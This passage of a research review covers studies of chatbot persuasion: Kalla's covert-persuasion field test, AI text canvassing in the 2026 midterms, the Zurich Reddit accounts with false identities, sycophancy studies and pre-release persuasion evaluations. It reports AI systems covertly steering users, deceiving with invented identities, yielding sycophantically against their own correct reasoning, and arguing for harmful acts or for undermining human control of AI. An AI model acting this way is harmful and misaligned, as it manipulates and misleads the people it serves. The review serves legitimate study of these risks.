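A correlation like this could arise because better persuaders happen to use more facts, so the researchers also tested the effect directly by holding some models to the pace of the champion debaters, with messages averaging about 51 words and a wait of about 92 seconds before each one. The number of claims fell from about 37 to about 12, and the coached debaters were as persuasive as these slower models. Participants' ratings fell most for the strength of the arguments and for how much they had learned,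 as one would expect if information accounted for much of the models' persuasiveness.

The test cannot fully isolate the effect of information. A 51-word message has less room for examples and rebuttals as well as facts, and someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest. The researchers also changed message length and reply speed together, so the test cannot show which mattered more.

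It is also unclear whether information works as well on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action. They did not test a slowed model in the donation experiment, so its effect on giving is unknown.

### Could a speed limit serve as a control?

A limit on length and speed would appeal to a regulator because anyone can count words and seconds, whereas people disagree about which messages are manipulative.

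A limit on message length is hard to impose. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to write messages of a certain length, some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers had to adjust the instruction every day so that each model's average would match the debaters'. The new target is (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. This works for an experiment, but individual messages can still run well over the limit. An operator could cut messages off at a fixed length, but this might remove the end of an answer.

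Even if the limit were perfectly enforced, the models would still be persuasive. The slowed models were about as persuasive as coached champion debaters, and an operator can run thousands of them at once. A slow model could make more claims in a longer conversation, since the limit applies to each message, not to the total. The operator could also publish the model's arguments as ordinary text. In the levers study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Its studies were smaller, but if the finding is right, restricting conversation would achieve even less.

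A speed limit would make conversations considerably worse for users. Participants rated the slowed models' arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. They also felt less understood, by 6.8 points, and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6.4. The slowed models seemed 7.5 points more human, so a speed limit could also make it harder for people to notice that they are talking to a machine.

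These losses come from conversations in which the model was trying to persuade. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about the side effects of two medicines, or for help with a tenancy agreement, has more to lose from a 51-word answer that arrives after a minute and a half. The limit would also remove useful information, because the information that persuades people is often the information they need. For example, the resident who wants to know what the tram tax would cost her needs figures, and those figures may well persuade her.

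A limit on pace therefore makes little sense for chatbots in general. It is easier to defend for a chatbot that a campaign sets up to win votes, because slower replies would at least give people time to think. A gentler alternative is to let users set the pace by asking for one argument at a time and for the best evidence against it. None of these experiments tested whether people would do that, or whether it would help.

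### How long the effects last

Much of the change fades within weeks. In the levers study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so an initial shift of nine points would shrink to between three and four. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, about a third remained. Even this much persistence is unusual, because researchers seldom find any effect of political persuasion a month later.

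In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the 2026 contests. This was typically ten months after the conversation for people who had talked with laypeople, debaters or the models compared with them, and about five months after it for those in the canvasser experiment. The effects of both human and model persuaders had shrunk substantially. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, which leaves more room for choices in the analysis.

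Fading gives voters only limited protection, because a campaign can choose when to reach them. If the tram chatbot reaches the resident on the evening before the vote, any fading over the next month comes too late to affect her vote. A chatbot that people use every day could also renew its influence before it fades, but researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

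### What participants could and could not do

Participants in these experiments could object, ask for evidence, change their minds about a point and then change them back, or leave early. In the levers study, they needed only two exchanges to earn their fixed fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. This is reasonable evidence that many people will keep talking about politics with a chatbot once they have started.

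The 2026 contests give little evidence of whether participants would start such conversations themselves, because they had signed up for paid research. The human experts could pick issues that suited them, but the people they were trying to persuade had to discuss whatever came up. Someone with no interest in university free speech or the pension age would normally avoid discussing it for a quarter of an hour. People may also be easier to persuade on subjects they have never thought much about, which they would be least likely to bring up.

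Participants in the contests had less chance than usual to infer the persuader's motives, since they did not know whether it was human. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and many still changed their views. Knowing this was therefore not a complete defence. It may still have reduced the effect, but the study had no comparison group of uninformed participants to test this.

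Checking claims was the hardest task for participants in the contests, who received 37 in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds. The conversation also ended automatically if either side was inactive for four minutes. A participant could have looked up one or two claims, but not most of them. If a model gives reasons faster than anyone can check them, it is only partly engaged in rational persuasion, even if every claim is true.

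Participants also did not hear from the other side. In an election, voters who have talked to one campaign's chatbot will also see its opponents' advertisements, and most people can ignore both. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues, much as Simon does, that AI systems can out-debate people but cannot make them listen.

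## An eight-week field experiment and the 2026 election campaigns

People can ignore a campaign's chatbot, but many already use an AI assistant for other things, and whoever controls its instructions could slip political arguments into its answers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, tested how much this would change people's views. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The covert group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A comparison group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

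Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a policy question with two possible answers. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the tram example, they would be less than one point and nine points. A nine-point effect is similar to those in other experiments with assigned conversations.

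The covert effect is small enough to be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size and the analysis used only final attitudes, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to rule out zero. An effect two or three times as large would also be hard to rule out.

Participants in the covert group decided what to talk about, as users normally do, and could go eight weeks without mentioning the policy. The chatbot hid its aim, so they had little chance to recognise the persuasion. In the open conversation they could see that the AI was trying to persuade them, and it still changed their views much more.

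### Too few arguments or weak ones

A small average effect could mean that the policy rarely came up, or that the covert arguments did little when it did. If the chatbot affected only people who raised the policy, the average effect is the share who raised it multiplied by the effect on them. Several combinations would produce Kalla's result:

| Share of users who met the covert arguments | Effect on those users (standard deviations) | Compared with one open conversation |
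|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.36 | The same |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |

Low exposure could plausibly explain the whole result. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* cites an October 2026 Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used chatbots for information about that year's elections. If 8% of Kalla's participants had raised the policy and the covert arguments had moved them as far as an open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.029, close to the 0.034 he measured. The comparison is rough because a single economic policy should come up less often than elections in general, but people who use a chatbot for eight weeks have many chances to mention it, and a question about grocery prices might lead the chatbot to bring it up.

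Covert arguments may also be weaker, since a chatbot that has to hide its aim can't spend ten minutes answering every objection. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models explicitly told to argue for a side had a large persuasive effect, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. Kalla's covert chatbot falls between these two, because it had a side but could argue for it only in passing.

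However, advice with a hidden aim can still sway people. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best. Advisers secretly instructed to steer people away from the best option raised the share preferring a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones. At least three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful.

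Those participants had come for advice on the same question the adviser was meant to sway them on, and few would have had firm views about four unfamiliar products. Kalla's chatbot could argue only once its subject came up, and then against an opinion the user already held. Low exposure is therefore probably the main explanation, though resistance to each argument may have contributed.

The covert chatbot should behave like the unmodified one until the policy comes up, so its instructions can't affect who raises the policy for the first time. Researchers could therefore directly test how strong the covert arguments were by comparing users who raised the policy with the covert chatbot to users who raised it with the unmodified one.

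If low exposure protected Kalla's participants, the same covert instruction could have a much larger effect on topics people raise often, such as health or shopping, and an operator could increase its influence by having the chatbot steer conversations to its chosen topic.

### From the people who reply to everyone approached

A campaign that contacts voters faces the same multiplication:

average effect on everyone approached = share who engage × effect on those who engage

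Chen, Kalla and colleagues built *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) around these two steps, which political scientists call receiving a message and accepting it. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about five points higher roughly five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy had about the same effect.

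The researchers then tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms. An advertisement offering $1 for a conversation reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the conversation had a lasting effect of five points on those 73, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 points (0.009 × 5).

Larger numbers come from text-message canvassing in the 2026 US midterms, which CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes. A chatbot texts a voter, who can reply, ignore it or ask it to stop. The campaign supplies its website, speeches and press releases, and one vendor restricts its chatbot to that material. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a conversation with his chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more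 than three million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations.

Turning these figures into an estimate of persuasion takes several assumptions:

- Each text went to a different person. If Vector texted some voters repeatedly, the share of people who replied was higher than the table shows.
- One in 25 people who replied changed their voting intention, as in the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, and every change favoured the campaign.
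- People who did not reply were unaffected.
- People voted as they intended. David Rand, a senior author of that experiment, told AFP in the report carried by Vanguard that intentions and votes are not the same.

| | Parsi campaign | Vector Political |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 23,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations | 400 | 35,000 |
| Share who engaged | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Changed intentions (1 in 25) | 16 | 1,400 |
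| Average effect on everyone texted | 0.07 points | 0.05 points |

Using the 21-point effect of Kalla's open conversation instead of one in 25 raises the estimate for Parsi's campaign to 84 people, or 0.37 points. That is probably too high, because people are likely to be more attached to a candidate or party than to a view on one economic policy. If only a third of the one-in-25 effect lasts until election day, the earlier estimate of 16 people falls to about five.

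The weakest assumption is the one about people who did not reply. About 22,600 people received Parsi's text but had no conversation. If the text annoyed one in 1,400 of them enough to switch to his opponent, it would cancel the 16 votes he gained. People may well be annoyed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, and found that they reacted worse to attempts at persuasion and to contact from an AI.

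Some of the people who reply already support the candidate and have no vote to change. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, whereas the median conversation with paid participants in the US experiment lasted about six minutes. An hour-long conversation could have a larger effect, but no controlled study has measured that effect on these voters.

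The formula also leaves out what campaigns learn from the conversations. Convos.ai, a vendor of these chatbots, scores each person's support from 0 to 100 so that the campaign knows whom to contact again. Parsi's campaign told voters that they were texting a chatbot, which most states don't require, and planned to have human phone bankers follow up. Parsi himself called many of the voters whom the chatbot had ranked as strongly opposed to him. If one of those calls won a vote, the chatbot helped by identifying the voter, even though it hadn't persuaded them.

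### Why experiments may overstate real influence

Critics of the laboratory results argue that experiments guarantee the persuader people's attention, which is the hardest thing to get outside the lab. A better argument can't help a campaign with someone who deletes the text before reading it. This caps the average effect in the formula. If 1.7% of voters reply, a chatbot that converted all of them would still move only 1.7% of those it texted. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements once people are exposed to both, but this progress raises only the second number in the formula.

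The effect on those who engage may also be smaller outside the laboratory. Tadepalli argues that people who agree to discuss an issue with a chatbot probably don't hold strong views on it, and that participants trust the chatbot by default. Simon thinks changing someone's existing view is even harder than getting their attention.

Kalla's covert chatbot moved its users very little, even though it already had their attention for eight weeks and they had no warning that it would try to influence them. Low reply rates alone couldn't have shown this. Open persuasion gives users a reason to leave, while a covert operator has to wait until they raise the subject. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

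In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar view from AI's apparent lack of real-world influence. Although models beat professionals in experiments, Linch's best guess is that their persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies between that of the median person and that of the median professional. Linch reasons that if campaigns and governments had a tool as powerful as those experiments suggest, it should have produced visible successes by now.

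Tadepalli looked for such successes in the 2026 midterms and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and Republicans did badly. If the advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Covert influence operations have also done poorly. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

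The election results are weak evidence, though. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and the final polls would already reflect any earlier effect. A four-point polling error can also have many causes, such as misjudging who would turn out. More importantly, an AI-generated advertisement is a one-way message that can't answer a viewer's objection, so we can infer little about chatbots from its failure. The influence operations are also mostly evidence about posts, and a report on operations that OpenAI caught can't include successful ones that OpenAI missed.

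Cost estimates give the critics firmer support. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that winning a vote would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with online video advertising, using deliberately cautious assumptions about video. They asked 12 experts what share of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that chatbots would keep their full effect.

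If video costs five cents a viewer and has a lasting survey effect of five points, the 1% assumption implies one extra vote for every 2,000 viewers, or $100 a vote. The experts' median implies one for every 143 viewers, or about $7 a vote. Under the experts' median, video would be several times cheaper than a chatbot, and a campaign would have little reason to switch.

### When people ask for the argument

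The critics' case depends on people declining to listen, so it is weaker when people have asked to hear the other side. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich covertly ran AI accounts there. The experiment became public in 2025 and ended after an ethical backlash. According to Linch, the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated the same kind of written arguments, and GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile.

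Reddit users could ignore any comment, reply to it, look up its claims or read what other people had written, so the accounts succeeded with users who had most of the freedoms that laboratory experiments restrict. The two percentiles measure different things, because the contractors judged the quality of arguments while the Reddit users reported changes in their own opinions. The Reddit percentile also ranks the accounts against other commenters, and doesn't measure persuasive effect by comparing readers with people who never saw the comments.

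The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Moderators later released the AI comments with Reddit's permission, and *How Far Did They Go?* analyses how the comments used identity and claims of authority. The comments alone aren't enough to measure how much the false identities contributed, since that would require similar arguments without them. Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI to persuade illegitimately would lie too. That is a fair point about what bad actors might achieve, but because of the deception, the 98th percentile does not measure what honest argument can do.

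People often ask a chatbot to help them make a choice, but few start a political conversation by asking to be proved wrong. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 participants used a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book, without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. The participants had come to choose a book, so the chatbot did not have to get their attention or wait for the subject to come up.

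Some voters now use chatbots in the same way. Asharq Al-Awsat reports on a Yale study, conducted before the midterms, in which 36% of about 2,500 people who use a chatbot at least weekly asked one to help them choose a candidate. When users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The much lower Pew figure is a better guide to how many adults ask for this help unprompted, because the Yale participants were taking part in a study about elections. But voters who ignore every campaign text may still ask their own assistants whom to vote for, in which case the share who engage would no longer be 1.7%.

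### Small effects and close votes

An effect that looks negligible in an experiment can decide a close vote if enough people are exposed to it. Suppose 100,000 people vote on the tram project, and 30% of them use an assistant whose operator has secretly told it to favour the tram. Half of those users oppose the tram at first. If the assistant changes the votes of 1% of these 15,000 opponents, in line with Kalla's estimate, the tram gains 150 votes and its opponents lose 150. The margin changes by 300 votes, or 0.3 percentage points, which would erase a lead of 50.15% to 49.85%.

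The example assumes that Kalla's one-point effect is real, that it carries over from a survey answer to a vote, and that the tram comes up as often as his economic policy did. A local tax would probably come up more often just before a vote on it. The important difference from text canvassing is that opponents can see and answer a text campaign, but may not know that a popular assistant is working against them. The assistant's operator could also influence many votes at once without texting anyone.

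### Relationships longer than eight weeks

Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but someone may use an assistant for years. Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them and grew attached to them, though they noted that sustaining such relationships would be costly for a campaign. A company whose customers already pay for the assistant would not face that cost.

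The best evidence that a relationship can increase influence comes from a very small study of fraud. El Destape's *El lado oscuro de la IA* describes an experiment in which 22 people, who thought they were in a study of online friendship, exchanged messages for a week with a Claude agent and an experienced human scammer. At the end, both asked them to install an app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). Only one participant realised during the week that the AI was a machine. The result may not extend to politics, because participants had joined to make friends and the request seemed harmless. It does show that free choice can increase exposure to persuasion, since participants chose to send 80% of their messages to the AI, the more persuasive partner.

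People also seem to question their usual chatbot less than they could. A Rutgers University study covered by Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* analysed about 40 million messages from some 74,000 people in the US over a year. Users objected to an answer in 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for supporting evidence in 0.22%. These low rates do not prove that users accept answers uncritically, because many answers will have been correct and some users will have checked elsewhere or discounted what they read without saying so. But they give little reason to think users would expose a biased assistant by questioning it.

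Records like these can cover a much longer period than an experiment. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that they capture natural behaviour but can't by themselves show that a model's answers caused a change. If someone's views change over two years of use, the assistant may have changed them, or the person may have changed for other reasons and started asking different questions.

Today's assistants may also reinforce their users' existing views, an effect that Kalla's experiment did not test. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit in which 160 people put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterms, with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The bias came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and only two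 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice openly recommended a choice. The audit measured the slant of the answers, not their effect on anyone's views. If such answers have an effect over several years, they would probably make people surer of what they already think, which an experiment that measures whether people change their minds would miss.

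## Debates in which the user changes the chatbot's position

Most experiments on AI persuasion record how a conversation changes the person but not how it changes the chatbot. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded both in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They gave each of 266 US adults one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether high schools should require community service. Participants rated and explained their view, and the researchers then set GPT-4o to argue the opposite.

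The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One debated a standard chatbot, and another debated a personalised chatbot whose system prompt described the participant's background, personality and opening argument. Both groups had to talk for at least ten minutes and send at least five messages. The control group spent ten minutes on a fixed statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

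### How far each side moved

Participants rated their agreement before and after the debate, and the researchers asked the model for its rating at the end. They converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 5 and measured how far each side had moved, in either direction. To follow the debate turn by turn, they had a second model, GPT-4.1, compare each message with the same speaker's next one and label any change of position. A researcher who checked a sample agreed with about 90% of the labels.

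| Group | People's average change | Chatbot's average change | Gap between them, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | none possible | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 → 1.71 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 → 1.65 |

People who debated the standard chatbot moved only 0.12 points more than people who read the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot moved ten times as far, though on average it stopped short of neutral. In 133 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended closer together without swapping positions. The chatbot had moved further in 89 of these and the person in 36. Both sides became less likely to change position as the debate went on.

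Users and chatbots both shifted more when the chatbot was personalised, but the study is too small to be sure that personalisation was the reason. The personalised chatbot shifted 0.29 points more on average than the other chatbot, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.34 points either way on that difference. Users shifted only 0.06 points more with the personalised chatbot.

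The chatbot was especially likely to shift after a participant told a personal story. For example, it moved towards one participant's view after they described having the most community service hours in their class while taking college courses and playing two sports. The evidence for this pattern is weak because GPT-4.1 also identified the tactics, often wrongly. In the check reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, it correctly found 31 tactics in users' messages and wrongly reported another 30.

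*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested personal stories more directly by having two copies of one model debate for ten rounds. The defender abandoned its position significantly more often when the challenger had instructions to argue from invented personal experience. Giving the defender a profile of the challenger did not have this effect.

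Personal stories had a less clear effect on people. Among the 73 participants who changed their opinion, 83% of shifts followed a question from the chatbot about a real organisation or source. Participants rated replies that drew on their own story as persuasive more often than other replies, but the participant with the service hours liked such a reply and became surer of their original view.

The chatbot's system prompt allowed it to change position ("evolve your stance") if the user made compelling points, and did not instruct it to persuade anyone. Its movement therefore does not show that it would abandon a side it had firm orders to defend. The measure may also overstate the movement, because the chatbot started at one end of the scale, so any error in its final rating would look like movement towards the user. In a check of 50 final arguments, the chatbot's own rating matched the majority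 view of two people and GPT-4.1 only 66% of the time.

### What participants noticed

Participants also rated how similar the chatbot's position was to theirs at the start and end. Compared with the control group, participants with the standard chatbot thought the gap had closed by 29% of the length of the scale, but it had actually closed by 44%. With the personalised chatbot, the perceived change was 36% and the actual change was 48%. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally sycophantic.

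Jiang and colleagues conclude that people misjudge a model's influence on them. Their evidence is indirect, because they asked participants how far apart the two positions were, not how far the chatbot had moved them. But underestimating how far the chatbot moved can itself mislead people. If the resident argues against the tram for ten minutes and doesn't notice the chatbot's position shifting toward hers, she may treat its final answer as independent support for her view when it partly reflects what she said.

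### Why larger experiments found bigger effects

The large experiments described earlier found that conversations with chatbots moved people by up to about ten points out of 100. On that scale, the 0.12-point difference in this study is about three points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to 12. With only about 83 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect as large as the others found.

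The control group also read an argument against their own view. In the levers study, a short written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, so the conversation would add roughly three points. Jiang and colleagues found a similar difference, but the interval is wide, so the match is partly luck. Their measure also counts participants who became more entrenched the same as those the chatbot persuaded, so it doesn't measure persuasion in the usual sense.

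The instructions and the model probably mattered too. The large experiments told their chatbots to persuade, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked theirs to be respectful and ask probing questions. They also used the older and less persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions tested in the levers study.

The topics were also chosen from daily life, and any that needed specialist knowledge were removed. People may hold firmer views on school rules or parking fees than on the more remote policies in some other experiments. The chatbot always opposed the participant, but this is a less likely explanation, because people who started out opposed moved the most in the larger studies.

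### Why models yield

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when the facts or good judgement call for disagreement. The usual explanation is that it comes from training on human approval. Developers ask people to compare pairs of replies, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the training rewards agreement.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreeable replies in three collections of human ratings. In the collection with the strongest pattern, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, the two figures were almost equal. Much of the preference was for agreeing with valid claims, but in one collection raters strongly favoured agreement even with invalid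 claims about morality and relationships.

Developers also use AI models to grade replies, which can add to the problem. When the researchers had Claude write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded replies that validated the user's views. A small Llama model trained on criteria for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when trained on criteria that favoured the opposite values. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often.

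Models often begin yielding to users' disagreement before any training on human approval. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 snapshots of 30 open models at different stages of training. They inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. One model was initially 24 percentage points more likely to reverse the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. This gap grew to 59 points soon after examples of following instructions entered the training data. Later training made yielding stronger in some models and weaker in others. Training on human approval therefore explains yielding at most in part, and learning to follow instructions may also contribute.

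The neutral remark was needed as a control because models sometimes drop a position without any pressure. At an early stage, the same model reversed the inserted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. Jiang and colleagues had no comparison debate in which the user didn't argue back, so they can't tell how much of their chatbot's change in position came from the user's arguments.

Information about the user can make a chatbot yield more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Their users were invented, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found a similar tendency with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people.

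### Why fixed tests and instructions fall short

A campaign can set up its chatbot to argue for a tram, but a user may change the chatbot's position during the debate. In an example from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), the system prompt instructed a model to argue that nations should prioritise space colonisation over deep-sea exploration. The user repeated the same disagreement for four turns without offering evidence, and by the fifth turn the model was arguing the opposite case.

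Short tests can miss this. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who never gives in and who adapts each challenge to the last reply, in conversations of up to 25 turns. Each question contained either a false assumption or a stereotype, and the table shows how often each model ended up endorsing it.

| Model | False assumption: by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
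|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In a few of the failures on false assumptions (2% to 8% of questions), the model had the answer wrong at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have biased its own score. Few real users would argue the same point for 25 turns, so these figures describe what persistence can achieve rather than what usually happens. Models gave in substantially less often when the researchers replaced the adaptive user with a prewritten script, so adaptation mattered as well as persistence.

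No developer could check every conversation. If a user can respond in three ways at each turn, such as agreeing, objecting or telling a story, there are 243 possible paths after five turns and 59,049 after ten. Testers have to sample these paths, and the results depend on which ones they choose. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a test of eleven leading models, the models that yielded most to a contrary opinion were often not the ones that yielded most to a bare challenge.

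Results for one model may not apply to a closely related model either. Huang and Cai found that models with the same base but different later training yield on different questions. For one large model, predictions based on its previous training stage identified the questions on which it yielded most with 90% precision, compared with 50% for predictions based on a sibling model. Developers therefore need to repeat these tests after further training, even if the base model stays the same.

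The resident can weaken the tram campaign's control over what she reads by getting its chatbot to concede a point, but she could also talk it out of a true claim. Either way, she changes only her own conversation, and the chatbot starts the next visitor's with its original instructions.

### Training a model to hold its position

Better knowledge alone may not stop a model from yielding. Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed, this reasoning still contained the correct position. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning contained a planned correction and described agreement as a lie, but the reply omitted the correction.

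In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose training models to resist persuasion. They started with 9,566 records of human behaviour and used GPT-4o to add explanations of how people with different personalities resist persuasion. They trained models to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning against a simulated persuader, mainly rewarding the model for keeping its stance on topics it strongly supported or opposed.

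The researchers tested two Qwen models against eight persuaders. They report that training reduced the average shift in opinion by 62% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger one, although the individual scores published for the smaller model imply a reduction of about 60%. Scores on general coding and science tests did not fall.

Those tests don't show whether the trained models still accept good arguments. The reward favours keeping a strong stance whether or not it is correct, so it could produce stubbornness as easily as good judgement. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found this problem in earlier work. Training only for resistance cut the rate at which models accepted misinformation by 46 percentage points, but it also made them reject valid corrections. Training for both resistance and acceptance cut that rate by 38 points and gave the best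 overall accuracy.

Many tests would not distinguish a model that withstands empty pressure from one that ignores a good reason. *FIGS* (2026) points out that an existing test of five-turn debates gives both the same score. To measure whether a model is justified in holding its position, a test has to include users who are right.

A model that holds its position could also be more persuasive. The chatbot in Jiang and colleagues' study drifted towards the middle, whereas a steadier one would keep supplying arguments for its side. The large experiments suggest that much of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from the information it provides. But conceding a point can make a speaker seem fair, and a chatbot that never concedes may provoke reactance. Liu and colleagues tested only whether their trained models resisted persuasion, so their results don't show whether the models also became more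 persuasive.

The danger of a steady chatbot depends on who chose its position. Steadiness helps the user when the chatbot is defending a well-supported fact, but the tram chatbot's steadiness would mainly help the campaign. A developer could try to keep the helpful kind without the other by training the model to concede sound objections even when an operator has told it to argue one side. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to debate the original or the trained model, give some of them a sound objection to raise, and measure both whether the model concedes and how much people's views change.

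## Tests before release, with simulated and with human listeners

Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it will manipulate people by examining what it writes or by measuring its effect on the people who talk to it. Examining the text is far cheaper because a second language model can play the listener. Measuring the effect takes hundreds or thousands of participants and would be unethical for the most dangerous topics.

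### Counting attempts to persuade

No ethics board would approve an experiment testing how many people a chatbot can talk into joining a terrorist group. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by counting a model's attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. Its test, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, counts any message that appears meant to change or reinforce what someone believes or intends to do.

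The model under test plays the persuader, with a system prompt to persuade the user of a given statement "as if your life depends on it". A simulated listener, usually GPT-4o, plays someone who rates the statement between 0 and 20 on a scale where 100 means definitely true, and opens the conversation by explaining this view. After each of the persuader's replies, an evaluator model (also usually GPT-4o) decides whether the reply was an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model checks for outright refusals.

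The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial claims, conspiracy theories, proposals to undermine human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful, such as torture and mass murder. All the models argued for the harmless statements every time. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for some of the controversial claims and the proposals to undermine human control.

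GPT-4o attempted persuasion for 59 of the 100 statements about clearly harmful acts, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so for around 30. When the researchers turned the same statements into direct requests for help, GPT-4o refused all 100. Its safeguards against helping with these acts often didn't prevent it from trying to persuade someone to commit them.

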